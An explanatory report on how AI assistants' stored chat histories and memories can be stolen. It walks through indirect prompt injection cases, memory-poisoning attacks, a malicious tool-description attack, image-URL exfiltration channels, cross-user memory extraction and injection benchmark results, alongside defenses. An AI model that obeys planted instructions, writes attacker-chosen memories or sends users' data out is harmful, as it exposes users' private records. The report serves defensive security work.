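# Stealing stored conversations from AI assistants: routes, outbound channels and controls

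## What a long-lived assistant stores and how it can be stolen

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Early versions started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Current versions bring facts and past exchanges into new conversations, search old conversations on request and, with the user's permission, read the user's email, files and calendar. Much of what they hold is private. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people bring health questions to ChatGPT each week.

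A session is one continuous conversation or task between a user and an assistant. Its transcript is the stored record of messages, replies, uploaded files and the results of any tools the assistant used. Session data includes transcripts and anything software derives from them or attaches to them, such as memories, summaries, search indexes and access tokens. Exfiltration means moving data out to someone who has no right to it.

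### How information passes from one session to the next

Apart from what it learned in training, a language model can use only the text in its context window, which is the text it can read when producing its next output. Every kind of assistant memory therefore relies on software outside the model to select stored text and place it in the context window. Security depends on what text is stored and who can influence the selection.

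Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, describe the usual design as a loop of four stages.

1. **Retrieve.** The software collects the recent steps of the current session, which it discards when a new session starts. It also searches long-term memory, a database of facts and past exchanges that persists across sessions. For that search it turns each stored record into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning close together. It does the same with the incoming text and takes the *k* records that lie nearest.
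2. **Plan.** The model reads the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the retrieved records, a list of available tools and the incoming text. It then produces either a final answer or a request to use a tool.
3. **Act.** The software runs the tool, and the tool's reply becomes the next incoming text.
4. **Write.** The software saves the exchange, sometimes after summarising it.

The loop repeats until the model answers or reaches a limit, commonly 5 to 20 tool calls per question. From the second pass onward, the incoming text is a tool's reply rather than the user's question, so that reply determines which private records the search brings up. If the tool fetched a web page, whoever wrote that page has some influence over what the assistant recalls about its user.

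Products differ in how much they load in advance. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved facts, which grew mostly when users explicitly asked it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads across past chats and writes its own synthesis, and in 2026 it rebuilt the memory system around that process. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, saved files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude has a search over past chats, which appears in the conversation as a tool call, and a separate memory, which Claude writes as individual topics during the conversation. Chat now shares that memory with Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer delegated tasks, according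 to the company's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

Stored text that the software loads in advance is already in the context window with whatever else enters it. Retrieving stored text through a search takes an extra step, which leaves a visible trace. This is only a modest advantage, since an attacker can also plant an instruction to run the search.

A connector lets the assistant read or act in another service, such as email or file storage. Connectors add to the private record and bring in text that other people wrote.

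### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies, though the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term prompt injection, distinguishes it from jailbreaking. A user who jailbreaks a model is trying to talk it out of its own rules, whereas the user is the victim of an indirect injection.

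Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which pass the user's input separately so that the database never interprets it as a command. Language models have no such separation. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the software joins trusted instructions, web pages, emails and tool outputs into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and the same layers of the model process all of it. David C writes that the model has no categories of data and instruction inside it and only predicts the next token.

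Developers try to add a boundary between instructions and outside content. They wrap outside content in markers, label it by role, train models to give the user's instructions priority, and run detectors over incoming text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls markers and labels useful practice but adds that they "do not create a hard security boundary". *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* points out that a detector trained to recognise injected text may react to its wording without showing whether the text controls the model's response. Willison objects that vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can rephrase and try again.

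It is still unclear whether the flaw is permanent. The survey treats stronger separation as a research direction and suggests approaches such as context regions with fixed types and external policy engines that decide which content may authorise an action. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem. He prefers to regard the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone with fewer privileges can trick into using its own privileges for them. Both views lead to much the same plan for securing an assistant today, which is to assume that some injections will succeed and to use safeguards outside the model to limit what a hijacked assistant can do.

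Injections are already present on the open web, but they are rare. Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, examined 1.2 billion URLs and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, so a user who checked the page first would not have seen them. The low rate offers little protection to someone who is specifically targeted, because an attacker can email that person an injection and wait for the assistant to read it.

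### The lethal trifecta

A successful injection can steal data only if the assistant also has access to private data and can communicate externally in a way that could carry that data out. Willison called the combination of these two capabilities with exposure to untrusted content the "lethal trifecta".

This kind of theft requires all three conditions at once, so removing any one of them prevents it. An attacker can still take control of an assistant that has no private data, but it has nothing worth sending. If no untrusted content reaches the assistant, the attacker cannot give it instructions. The third condition is an outbound channel, meaning any path, intended or not, by which data can leave the assistant's system. If all such channels are closed, a hijacked assistant might collect the user's whole history and even print it on the user's screen, but the attacker would receive nothing.

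In practice, two parts of the trifecta are hard to remove. Private data is the reason for having a long-lived assistant. Untrusted content is hard to keep out because it includes every web page, incoming email and shared document, and memory makes this harder still. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain in which an assistant reads a manipulated web page, summarises it into a memory entry, and retrieves that entry days or weeks later in an unrelated session, where it steers the assistant's use of tools. A session may therefore contain untrusted content even if the user opens none during it. Anyone checking for the trifecta has to check across the whole life of the memory store, since the untrusted text may have arrived days before the private data.

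Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, considers the remaining condition, a channel for sending data out, by far the easiest to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. Past repairs support his view. His 2025 article lists more than a dozen products with flaws of this type, from ChatGPT and Google Bard to Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the channel the data had left through.

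OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that applies the same idea to many features. It limits browsing to cached pages, may stop ChatGPT from displaying images in ordinary replies, turns off the deep research and agent modes, and prevents code written in Canvas, the editing workspace, from reaching the network. OpenAI says the setting disables such tools "deterministically", meaning that a fixed rule blocks them and no model has to judge whether a request looks suspicious. This is an example of egress control, in which a rule enforced outside the model determines which outbound requests the system allows.

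OpenAI acknowledges that the setting has limits. Injected text can still reach the model and distort an answer. The setting does not change memory, file uploads, conversation sharing, or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Data can still leave through apps that an administrator has enabled. Willison infers that, with the setting off, ChatGPT's defaults do not robustly protect against a determined attacker.

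Another approach removes one of the conditions for theft during a single task. David C recommends that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party, a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant summarising a stranger's email would then have no access to the user's history, because the stranger has no such access.

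### Three routes to the same record

The trifecta describes theft through the assistant, in which an attacker manipulates it into handing over data it can read. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* documents a case. At the time, ChatGPT placed recent conversation content and memories in the system prompt, so an injection in a web page or PDF could reach them directly. The data left in an image request to a domain that OpenAI's filter treated as safe, but where an outsider could open an account and read the server logs. Embrace The Red had reported the filter bypass in October 2024 and had not heard of a fix from OpenAI when it published the demonstration.

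A thief can also take *the stored copies directly*, without going through the assistant. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores its transcripts unencrypted on the user's computer. Anthropic states that the operating system's file permissions are their only protection, so malicious software running under the user's account can read them. A stolen password or an exposed database gives similar access to copies on a server. None of these thefts requires an injection or depends on the trifecta.

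The remaining route is *observing traffic*. Encryption hides the words sent between user and assistant, but someone on the network path can still see the size and timing of the packets, which can reveal a conversation's topic. This yields less than a transcript, but the observer accesses neither the assistant nor the storage, so the logs of both show nothing.

Controls that block one route usually don't block another. Lockdown Mode does not protect a transcript on a stolen laptop. Encrypting a database protects it from a thief who copies the disk, but does not stop prompt injection, because the assistant must decrypt the text to use it. Encryption can also limit an assistant's features. Anthropic says that Claude users cannot search past chats if their enterprise manages its own encryption keys, because the conversation content is encrypted.

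### Taking an inventory

Defenders need to know how many copies of a conversation exist before they choose controls. The most dependable way to find out is to follow one realistic conversation through the system and note every place where software stores any part of it. It helps to put a unique, made-up value in the test document and search every store for it. For each copy, the inventory records who can read it and whether the assistant can reach it in a later session. The user's settings page is not an adequate substitute for this inventory. OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary is a high-level view and may omit details and sources that memory can draw on.

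Suppose a user named Dana uploads a PDF of a blood test through an assistant's desktop app and asks whether her blood sugar is too high. The assistant fetches last year's result from her connected cloud drive and runs a short script to chart the two. Dana gives the answer a thumbs-up and sends her sister a link to the conversation. A real product may not make every copy described below, but most of these copies are ordinary, according to the documentation of the large products.

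**Chat history and the saved upload.** The transcript now holds Dana's question, the text of the report and the assistant's interpretation. ChatGPT usually stores the PDF separately as well. OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT* explains that it automatically saves eligible uploads to a file library, from which the user can attach them to later chats. Deleting the chat doesn't delete the library copy, and the chat may keep the file's content even if the user deletes the library copy. Private modes reduce the number of copies but don't eliminate them. Claude's incognito chats stay out of the user's history, but on Team and Enterprise plans the organisation's data exports include them.

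The assistant may write a **memory entry** such as "Dana is watching her blood sugar". OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can create memories from conversations about health when memory is on, but not directly from synced medical records. Claude does not save health topics to memory unless the user opts in. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate saved memory in ChatGPT, and it does not delete the related memory entries in Claude.

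**Retrieval index.** To make old conversations searchable, the software typically cuts them into passages and stores an embedding of each, often next to the passage itself. The index is easy to overlook because users don't see it, but it may hold most of the lab report in readable form.

**Sandbox file.** The charting script ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment for the assistant's code, which received its own copy of the numbers. A clean-up can also miss temporary folders. Claude Code keeps a scratch folder for each session, which its command for purging a project's data does not delete.

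**Local log.** Desktop apps and coding agents may keep a log on the user's own disk. Claude Code's local transcript records anything that passes through a tool, including file contents and any password a command prints. Anthropic documents this local copy separately from the one on its servers, and each has its own retention setting. A memory dump made while troubleshooting is worse because it contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held, and neither the automatic clean-up nor the purge command removes it.

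**Connected service.** Last year's result is still in Dana's cloud drive, and the transcript now holds a new copy. OpenAI says that when a user disconnects a service like this from ChatGPT, the assistant loses future access, but conversations that already used the data keep it.

**Telemetry vendor.** Software companies collect crash reports and performance traces, often through an outside monitoring firm. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists interaction logs and crash and debug information among the data Google collects. Whether such records include Dana's lab values depends on whether a developer attached the prompt text to the trace. Inspecting real traces would show whether that happened.

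Google has human reviewers, some of them at outside service providers, read a subset of Gemini chats. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to those providers. The reviewed copies remain after the user deletes the original chat. Disconnecting the account may not hide Dana's identity, because a lab report normally has the patient's name at the top.

OpenAI says that anyone who has a **shared link** can view the conversation. A link from a personal account shows a snapshot, but a link from a company workspace can include messages added after sharing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. Locking a chat does not delete its link.

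**Backup.** Deleted data can remain in copies that providers keep for recovery. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* notes that backups may hold a library file for some time after it is gone from the active system.

The table gives the result for a typical design. An actual inventory would replace each entry with what the system in question does.

| Copy | Who can read it | Can the assistant reach it? |
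|---|---|---|
| Chat history | Dana; anyone signed in as Dana; authorised provider staff; workspace administrators with export rights | Yes, if search or reference to past chats is on |
| Saved upload | The same people, plus anyone to whom Dana gives access | Yes |
| Memory entry | Dana; anyone signed in as Dana; administrators through exports | Yes, by design |
| Retrieval index | Engineers and database operators; anyone who breaks into the database | Yes, through search |
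| Sandbox file | Code in the same sandbox; authorised provider staff | Yes during the session; later only if the environment persists |
| Local app or agent log | Any person or program with Dana's permissions on that computer | Yes, if the assistant can read local files |
| Connected service | Dana; the service's operator; people with access to the file | Yes, while the connection lasts |
| Telemetry vendor | The vendor's staff; developers who use its dashboard | Normally no, unless someone connects the dashboard as a tool |
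| Reviewer sample | Reviewers, including outside contractors | No |
| Share link | Anyone who has the link | Only as a web page, if it can browse and has the address |
| Backup | Storage administrators | Not until someone restores it |

Where the last column is "yes", a single injection may be enough to expose the copy, so the defender needs to control outbound channels as well as who can open the store. A copy that the assistant cannot reach is safe from injection, and its protection depends on access rights, encryption and deletion. The local log is a particular concern because it is exposed to both injection and direct access, and the people who run the server often cannot see it.

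An inventory also goes out of date quickly. When OpenAI launched its health feature in July 2026, it said that ChatGPT would ask permission by default before using connected records, and that conversations drawing on those records would not be used to train its models. By November, its help page listed "Allow low-risk actions" as the default permission, and whether those conversations were used for training depended on the user's general model-improvement setting. The synced records were still excluded from training.

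## Checking whether planted instructions can reach the chat history

Stealing chat history through prompt injection takes several steps, and a defender can test each one separately. Hostile text has to enter the context window, and the model has to follow the instructions in it. The private history has to be in the context window at that point or available through a tool the model can call. The data then has to leave through an outbound channel. In some attacks, the assistant also saves the attacker's instruction to long-term memory, so the theft continues in later sessions.

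### SpAIware and the order of its repairs

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, describes an early attack, from 2024, that went through every stage in ChatGPT's macOS app. When the user opened a web page or document containing hidden instructions, ChatGPT followed them and used its memory tool to save an instruction to send all later messages and replies to Rehberger's server. ChatGPT loaded its memories into every new conversation, so the saved instruction was present in each one. The app sent the data by requesting an invisible image from the server, with the data included in the image's address.

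OpenAI took a long time to close the channel. It received a report of the image problem in April 2023 and in December added a check on whether an address was safe to display, but only in the web app. The check ran in the app itself, so each app needed its own. The iOS app lacked it, as did the macOS and Android apps when OpenAI released them in 2024. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could write false memories, and OpenAI closed the ticket as a model safety issue rather than a security one. He sent a demonstration of the whole attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September.

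That repair blocked the outbound channel, but a web page could still write to memory, as Rehberger noted when he published. One of his injections had stopped working during the summer, and he found another that worked. Anyone testing an assistant should therefore repeat the test in every app the vendor ships and record which stage of the attack each repair blocks. If a vendor blocks one outbound channel but leaves memory writable, the planted instruction stays in place and can be used again once someone finds another channel.

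SpAIware could only collect conversations that took place after the infection. The attack Embrace The Red demonstrated in 2025 could also steal earlier ones, because the system prompt already contained recent conversations. Defenders can check for this exposure by listing everything the software loads into a new session before the user types anything. Rehberger also recommended that OpenAI publish the list of domains its filter trusts and let enterprise customers set their own.

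### Text that arrives in a trusted position

Several documented attacks placed hostile text where the software treated text as trusted, which got around the labels that developers put on outside content.

The simplest case is a link whose address contains a prompt. Some assistants open such a link with the prompt already filled in. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, found that ChatGPT submitted the prompt automatically when the user clicked. The attacker's words then arrived as the user's own message in their signed-in session, so no label for outside content would apply to them.

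The security company Varonis found the same weakness twice in Microsoft Copilot. The earlier attack, Reprompt, gives more direct evidence about chat history. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that one click let the researchers take the target's name, location and details of specific events from the chat history. The attack kept running after the user closed the chat. Microsoft had fixed it by the time the article was published in January.

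Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the later attack, on the consumer version of Copilot. A link normally only filled in the prompt box, but an undocumented setting in the address made Copilot submit the prompt at once. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why automatic submission was impossible. Its explanations eventually included the setting and the protections meant to disable it. Defenders should assume outsiders can extract any information the model has about its own product.

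The submitted prompt could use all the access the user had given Copilot. Varonis lists Gmail, Google Drive, the calendar, OneDrive, past Copilot messages and stored memories as possible targets, and in one test run Copilot retrieved an email containing a password in plain text. Copilot sent the data out in the address of a web page that it fetched as if to summarise it. A separate flaw let a web page write to Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary.

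Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the patches on August 18, 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* gives its public vulnerability catalogue number as CVE-2026-24301 and its severity as 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, so users had nothing to install, but the details of the fix are not public. During the eight months before the patch, customers could have limited data loss by disconnecting services that Copilot did not need, which Varonis recommends in any case.

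### When one model reads for another

A common way to protect private history is to keep it away from the model that reads the web. Tenable found that OpenAI had done this in ChatGPT by having a second model, SearchGPT, open web pages. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or conversation, so an injection that took it over could not steal them directly.

Tenable had little difficulty getting SearchGPT to read an injection. It put one in the comment section of a blog and asked for a summary of the post. It also built a website on an obscure topic and waited for search engines to index it. The site sent the injection only to OpenAI's browsing software, so other visitors saw a clean page. An ordinary question on the topic led ChatGPT to the site, without the user having to name it or click anything.

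Tenable then got past the isolation through SearchGPT's answer. The injection made SearchGPT end its summary with further instructions, and the summary became part of the conversation. When the user sent the next message, ChatGPT followed those instructions, which appeared to be its own earlier words. A display bug hid the instructions from the user. ChatGPT sent private information out through image links that passed OpenAI's address check because they pointed to a well-known search engine. Tenable could use the same method to make ChatGPT save a memory that caused it to repeat the leak in every later conversation.

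Those steps cover all seven of Tenable's findings: three ways to get instructions in, a way to bypass the address check, the instruction passed between models, the display bug and the memory write. Tenable did most of its work on GPT-4o and confirmed that several of the attacks still worked on GPT-5, including the one that passed instructions through a blog comment. OpenAI fixed some of the flaws.

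The isolation failed because ChatGPT treated the summary as more trustworthy than the page it came from. Untrusted text can influence a model's summary of it, so the summary must be labeled untrusted too. The attack took effect only on the user's second message, so a tester who planted a harmless instruction in a page and stopped after asking for a summary would have missed it. The test should continue with an unrelated question and check whether the planted instruction affects the answer.

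### Tool descriptions

Hostile text can also come in a tool's description. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. Each tool provider runs a server that supplies descriptions of its tools, and the assistant loads them into its context window as soon as it connects, so they take effect before anyone uses the tool.

Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, from 2025, demonstrates the theft with a tool presented as a spelling checker. The tool's description included an instruction for the model to send it the entire conversation once the user typed a common polite phrase. The tool call was itself the outbound channel, so a filter on images or links would not have stopped the theft. An attacker could collect only the valuable conversations by choosing a rarer trigger, such as a number formatted like a bank account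 number, and the smaller number of calls would make the theft harder to notice. The theft could continue for as long as the tool remained installed.

Trail of Bits recommends reading every description before connecting and scanning for suspicious ones. The assistant's software should also store each description at first connection and alert someone if it changes, because a provider can supply an innocent description during the review and replace it later. Removing unused servers reduces the exposure further, as does requiring approval for each call, provided the user can see what the call contains. If an approval box showed only the name of a spelling checker, the user couldn't tell that the call would also send it the whole conversation.

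### Demonstrations and real thefts

All these cases are demonstrations by researchers. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone used CoSnitch in a real attack, and Rehberger, Tenable and Trail of Bits report no victims.

However, OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the attacks it sees against ChatGPT most often try to make the assistant take secret information from a conversation and send it to a third party. In most cases it knows of, the model refuses. If the model is persuaded, a separate check called Safe Url looks for information from the conversation in the outgoing request, and either asks the user to confirm the request or blocks it. OpenAI does not describe a case in which chat history reached an attacker.

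The lack of known victims is weak evidence that there have been none, because a customer whose history had leaked this way would have had few ways of finding out. Varonis found that a write to Copilot's memory left no log entry that security software would flag, and that the user received a normal-looking summary. According to Rehberger's April 2026 reading of Microsoft's documentation, memory actions in the business version of Copilot do not appear in audit logs.

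### Training and monitoring

Labels leave the decision to the model, so developers also train the model to decide correctly. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for its browser agent. OpenAI trained a language model to act as the attacker through reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding success. The attacker proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the browser agent against it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection and retries several times before settling on a final version. When the attacker finds a new kind of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore it.

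In one example, OpenAI's attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's reasoning. Still, training can only cover attacks that someone has found, or others similar enough for the same defense to work.

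Monitors are separate programs that check the model's inputs or actions. Anthropic uses both kinds, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Its injection probes inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. In auto mode, now the default setting in Claude Code, a second classifier also inspects the actions the model is about to take and blocks dangerous ones, so an attack has to get past both checks. The second check is useful because a harmful action can be easier to recognise than the text that caused it.

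OpenAI is sceptical of relying on the first kind alone. It cites a 2025 injection written as a routine email about a company restructuring, which worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request. Nothing in such an email looks like an attack on a computer. To catch it, a filter would have to judge whether the email was deceptive, often without knowing anything about the company.

### How often injections succeed

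Two system cards from September 2026 give recent figures. Both use a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks that Gray Swan, a security company, selected from its public competitions in hijacking AI agents. According to Anthropic's card, Gray Swan chose attacks that worked across several models. The attacks cover coding, tool use and controlling a computer through its screen, and the harmful outcomes include theft of private data. Anthropic also reports tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which refines its attacks through practice. In the table, a scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

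| Test | Model and protection | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, fixed attacks | Claude Fable 5.1, no injection-specific safeguards | 1.0% chance of a success within 15 attempts | Anthropic |
| Gray Swan benchmark, fixed attacks | GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 8.5% chance of a success within 15 attempts | OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) |
| OpenAI's automated attacker | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% of attacks succeeded | OpenAI |
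| Coding, stronger version of Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Fable 5.1, no probes | 56.87% of attempts; 38 of 40 scenarios broken | Anthropic |
| The same coding test | Claude Fable 5.1, probes on | 12.80% of attempts; 36 of 40 scenarios broken | Anthropic |
| Computer control, Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | Claude Fable 5.1, probes on | 0.07% of attempts; 2 of 14 scenarios broken | Anthropic |
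| Web browsing, attacks developed on an older model, 10 attempts per scenario | Claude Fable 5.1, no safeguards | 2.64% of attempts; 10 of 110 scenarios broken | Anthropic |
| The same browsing test | Claude Fable 5.1, auto mode on | No successes | Anthropic |

Results for a single model range from zero to more than half, mostly because the attacker and the task differ. In the coding test, Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, because real attackers know less about the target system and risk detection when they try repeatedly. The coding result is therefore better read as a stress test than as a forecast. But Anthropic also warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist them and still fail against new ones.

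The coding figures also show that a product's resistance can depend on a model the user did not choose. When Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a request as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger coding test. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through the older model, so a test of the newest model alone would have missed the product's weakness. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the two groups are not strictly comparable because the classifiers had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking.

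OpenAI's figure of 0.21% also needs care, because OpenAI trained Astra against attacks generated by the same general method as the test attacks. Astra did less well on Gray Swan's benchmark, at 8.5%, although this was a large improvement on the 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which covers the earlier GPT-5.6 results, points out that such percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a breach in a live product.

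Resistance has nevertheless improved quickly. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Without safeguards, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time. That rate comes from a different set of scenarios, but the difference between the two models is too large to dismiss.

None of these tests specifically measures the theft of a long chat history, so an operator whose assistant has memory and connectors needs to run its own test with such a history in place.

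### Whether resistance can be enough

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. It expects training and faster fixes to make attacks harder and more expensive. The Decoder, however, reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, and suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers.

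Later tests of the same model support a narrower claim, that a very low attack success rate in one product with its safeguards on may be real but does not carry over to other products or to untried attacks. In Anthropic's September card, attackers broke seven of 110 browser scenarios with the safeguards off and none with auto mode on. The stronger coding attacker broke all 40 of its scenarios, even with probes on. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Opus 5's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in the earlier report and 4.8% in September, though the September results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the classifiers could by then pass requests to older models.

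Much of the disagreement is about how much protection is enough. If the aim is to make thefts rare for the average user, better models and monitors are clearly helping. A company holding millions of private histories has a harder aim. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes at once, so even a small success rate would produce victims, and nobody can take back a history once it has leaked.

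OpenAI's design advice follows from the second aim. Its March 2026 article compares an assistant to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to recognise fraud, expects some fraud to succeed anyway, and has the payment system cap the refund. For an assistant with stored history, the equivalent is a limit on what it can read and send once outside text has entered the session. The defender can verify this limit directly, whereas testing the model's judgement gives only the success rate of the attacks tried.

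### Controls on writing to memory

Saving a memory is an action, so software outside the model can restrict it. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* shows how an attack can get around a simple restriction. Rehberger hid instructions in a biography of Albert Einstein and asked Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business version, to summarise it. Copilot gave a normal summary and ended by asking whether it had been helpful. When the user answered yes or no, Copilot saved the memory the attacker wanted. From then on, if the user typed a password or code, Copilot created a web preview that sent it to Rehberger's server.

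The delay made the memory write look like a response to the user, so a rule that allowed writes only after a user's message would have permitted it. Microsoft reported the memory attack fixed on December 6, 2025, and closed the preview channel on March 5, 2026. Rehberger thinks the memory fix was probably more training and content blocking, which would make the attack less likely to work but not impossible. He also showed that an injection could delete memories, so deletion needs the same protection as saving.

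**User confirmation.** Rehberger considers automatic saving acceptable when the user's original message clearly asked for it. Otherwise, he writes, the assistant should suggest a memory and wait for the user to confirm it. The app should show the exact text in a box outside the conversation, because an attacker who controls the model also controls what it writes in the chat. The model also shouldn't decide whether to ask. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with and without written instructions on when to seek approval. The model unintentionally disclosed data in 4.3% of cases without the instructions and 4.5% with them, although for GPT-5.6 Sol the instructions reduced the rate from 14.1% to 8.8%. Those tests used ambiguous tasks and confusing permissions, so they are weak evidence about deliberate attacks, but they do show that an instruction to ask is weaker than a rule that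 the software enforces.

**Recorded origin.** The software can record which session each memory entry came from and what outside content was in the context window at the time. It could then keep an entry that came from a web page out of sessions with access to email. This is harder where a background process writes memories from old chats, as ChatGPT's does, because the user has no single moment to approve a save. The process would have to copy the origin of its source material to everything it writes. Many sessions include some outside text, so much of the stored memory might be marked as coming from outside, and a strict rule would make memory considerably less useful.

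Varonis found that Copilot's memories never expired. An expiry date limits how long a planted instruction can work, but it also makes the assistant forget things the user wanted kept. A reasonable compromise is to give entries from outside sources a short life unless the user confirms them.

Having users review stored memories is an unreliable last resort. Rehberger advises users to do so regularly, but Varonis observes that most never do and that many do not know the memory store exists. Copilot displayed a notice that it had updated its memory, but in small type below the user's message. Review matters most after a suspected attack, because changing the password or signing out of every device does not remove a planted memory. Investigators need to see the full stored text and a history of additions and deletions, since an attacker may have removed the entry after using it.

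An operator can test these controls with a harmless made-up fact. The tester hides text in a web page telling the assistant to remember the fact, asks the assistant to summarize the page, and answers any question it asks. The tester then opens a new session and looks for the fact in the assistant's answers and in the memory store. If the fact was saved without anyone's approval, an attacker could have saved an instruction in the same place.

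## Limiting what the memory store reveals to other users and tools

When an assistant answers a question, its software may copy stored records into the context window, and from there the text can reach the person asking or any tool the model calls. Controls on writing to memory do not limit this, so an operator also has to control whose records a search can return and how much of their content goes to outside services.

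### How the search picks records

Most long-term memories use vector retrieval, the search by embeddings described earlier. Each embedding is a vector, usually of several hundred numbers, and the software scores every record by how closely its vector matches that of the request. The usual score is cosine similarity:

cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

Here q is the vector of the request and r is the vector of a record. The score is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. The *k* records with the highest scores enter the context window.

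Suppose Dana, whose blood test went through the assistant earlier, asks for a quick dinner idea, and *k* is 3. The three closest records might be her nut allergy, a recipe she liked and a note that she is watching her blood sugar. All three enter the context window, even if the answer is going to a recipe app that needs only the allergy. A plain top-*k* search returns *k* records even when none is a good match, so almost any request brings some private text into the context window. Some systems reduce this by setting a minimum match score or first checking whether a search is necessary.

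### One store for many users

If users' records share a store and the search covers all of it, one user's request can retrieve another user's records. Wang, He and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* with an attack called MEXTRA. They tested two research agents built on GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about electronic health records, and RAP shops online. Each had a memory of 200 past queries and their solutions, from which it retrieved examples when handling a new query. The attacker, an ordinary user who could only type requests, tried to recover the earlier queries. In a hospital, such a query can contain a patient's condition.

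With 30 prompts, the attacker obtained 50 of the 200 queries from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP. More than 80% of the prompts returned every query the search had retrieved. The totals stayed low mainly because different prompts retrieved the same records. EHRAgent retrieved four records per prompt (*k* = 4), so 30 prompts could have retrieved 120 different records, but they retrieved only 55.

The design of the memory strongly affected how many queries were stolen. Raising *k* from 1 to 5 consistently increased the number. Agents also lost more queries when they compared texts by edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. RAP lost 46 queries with edit distance and 26 with cosine similarity. When the store grew from 50 to 500 records, EHRAgent's losses rose from 31 queries to 59, although the share of the store stolen fell from 62% to 12%.

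Memory isolation blocks this route by labeling each record with its owner's identifier and searching only the signed-in user's records. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their agents lacked this isolation and that adding it would limit the attack. According to Gao and colleagues, ChatGPT and Claude tie memories to the user's account. Mem0, a memory service that developers can add to their assistants, keeps all users' records in the same physical database and separates them with filters on fields such as the user identifier.

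A filter protects only the queries that include it, so if a developer adds a search feature and forgets the filter, that feature searches everyone's records. The server should also take the user identifier from the signed-in session, never from text the model writes, because a hijacked model could write another user's identifier. An operator can test the separation between accounts by storing a made-up fact in one and searching for it from another, through every feature that reads memory.

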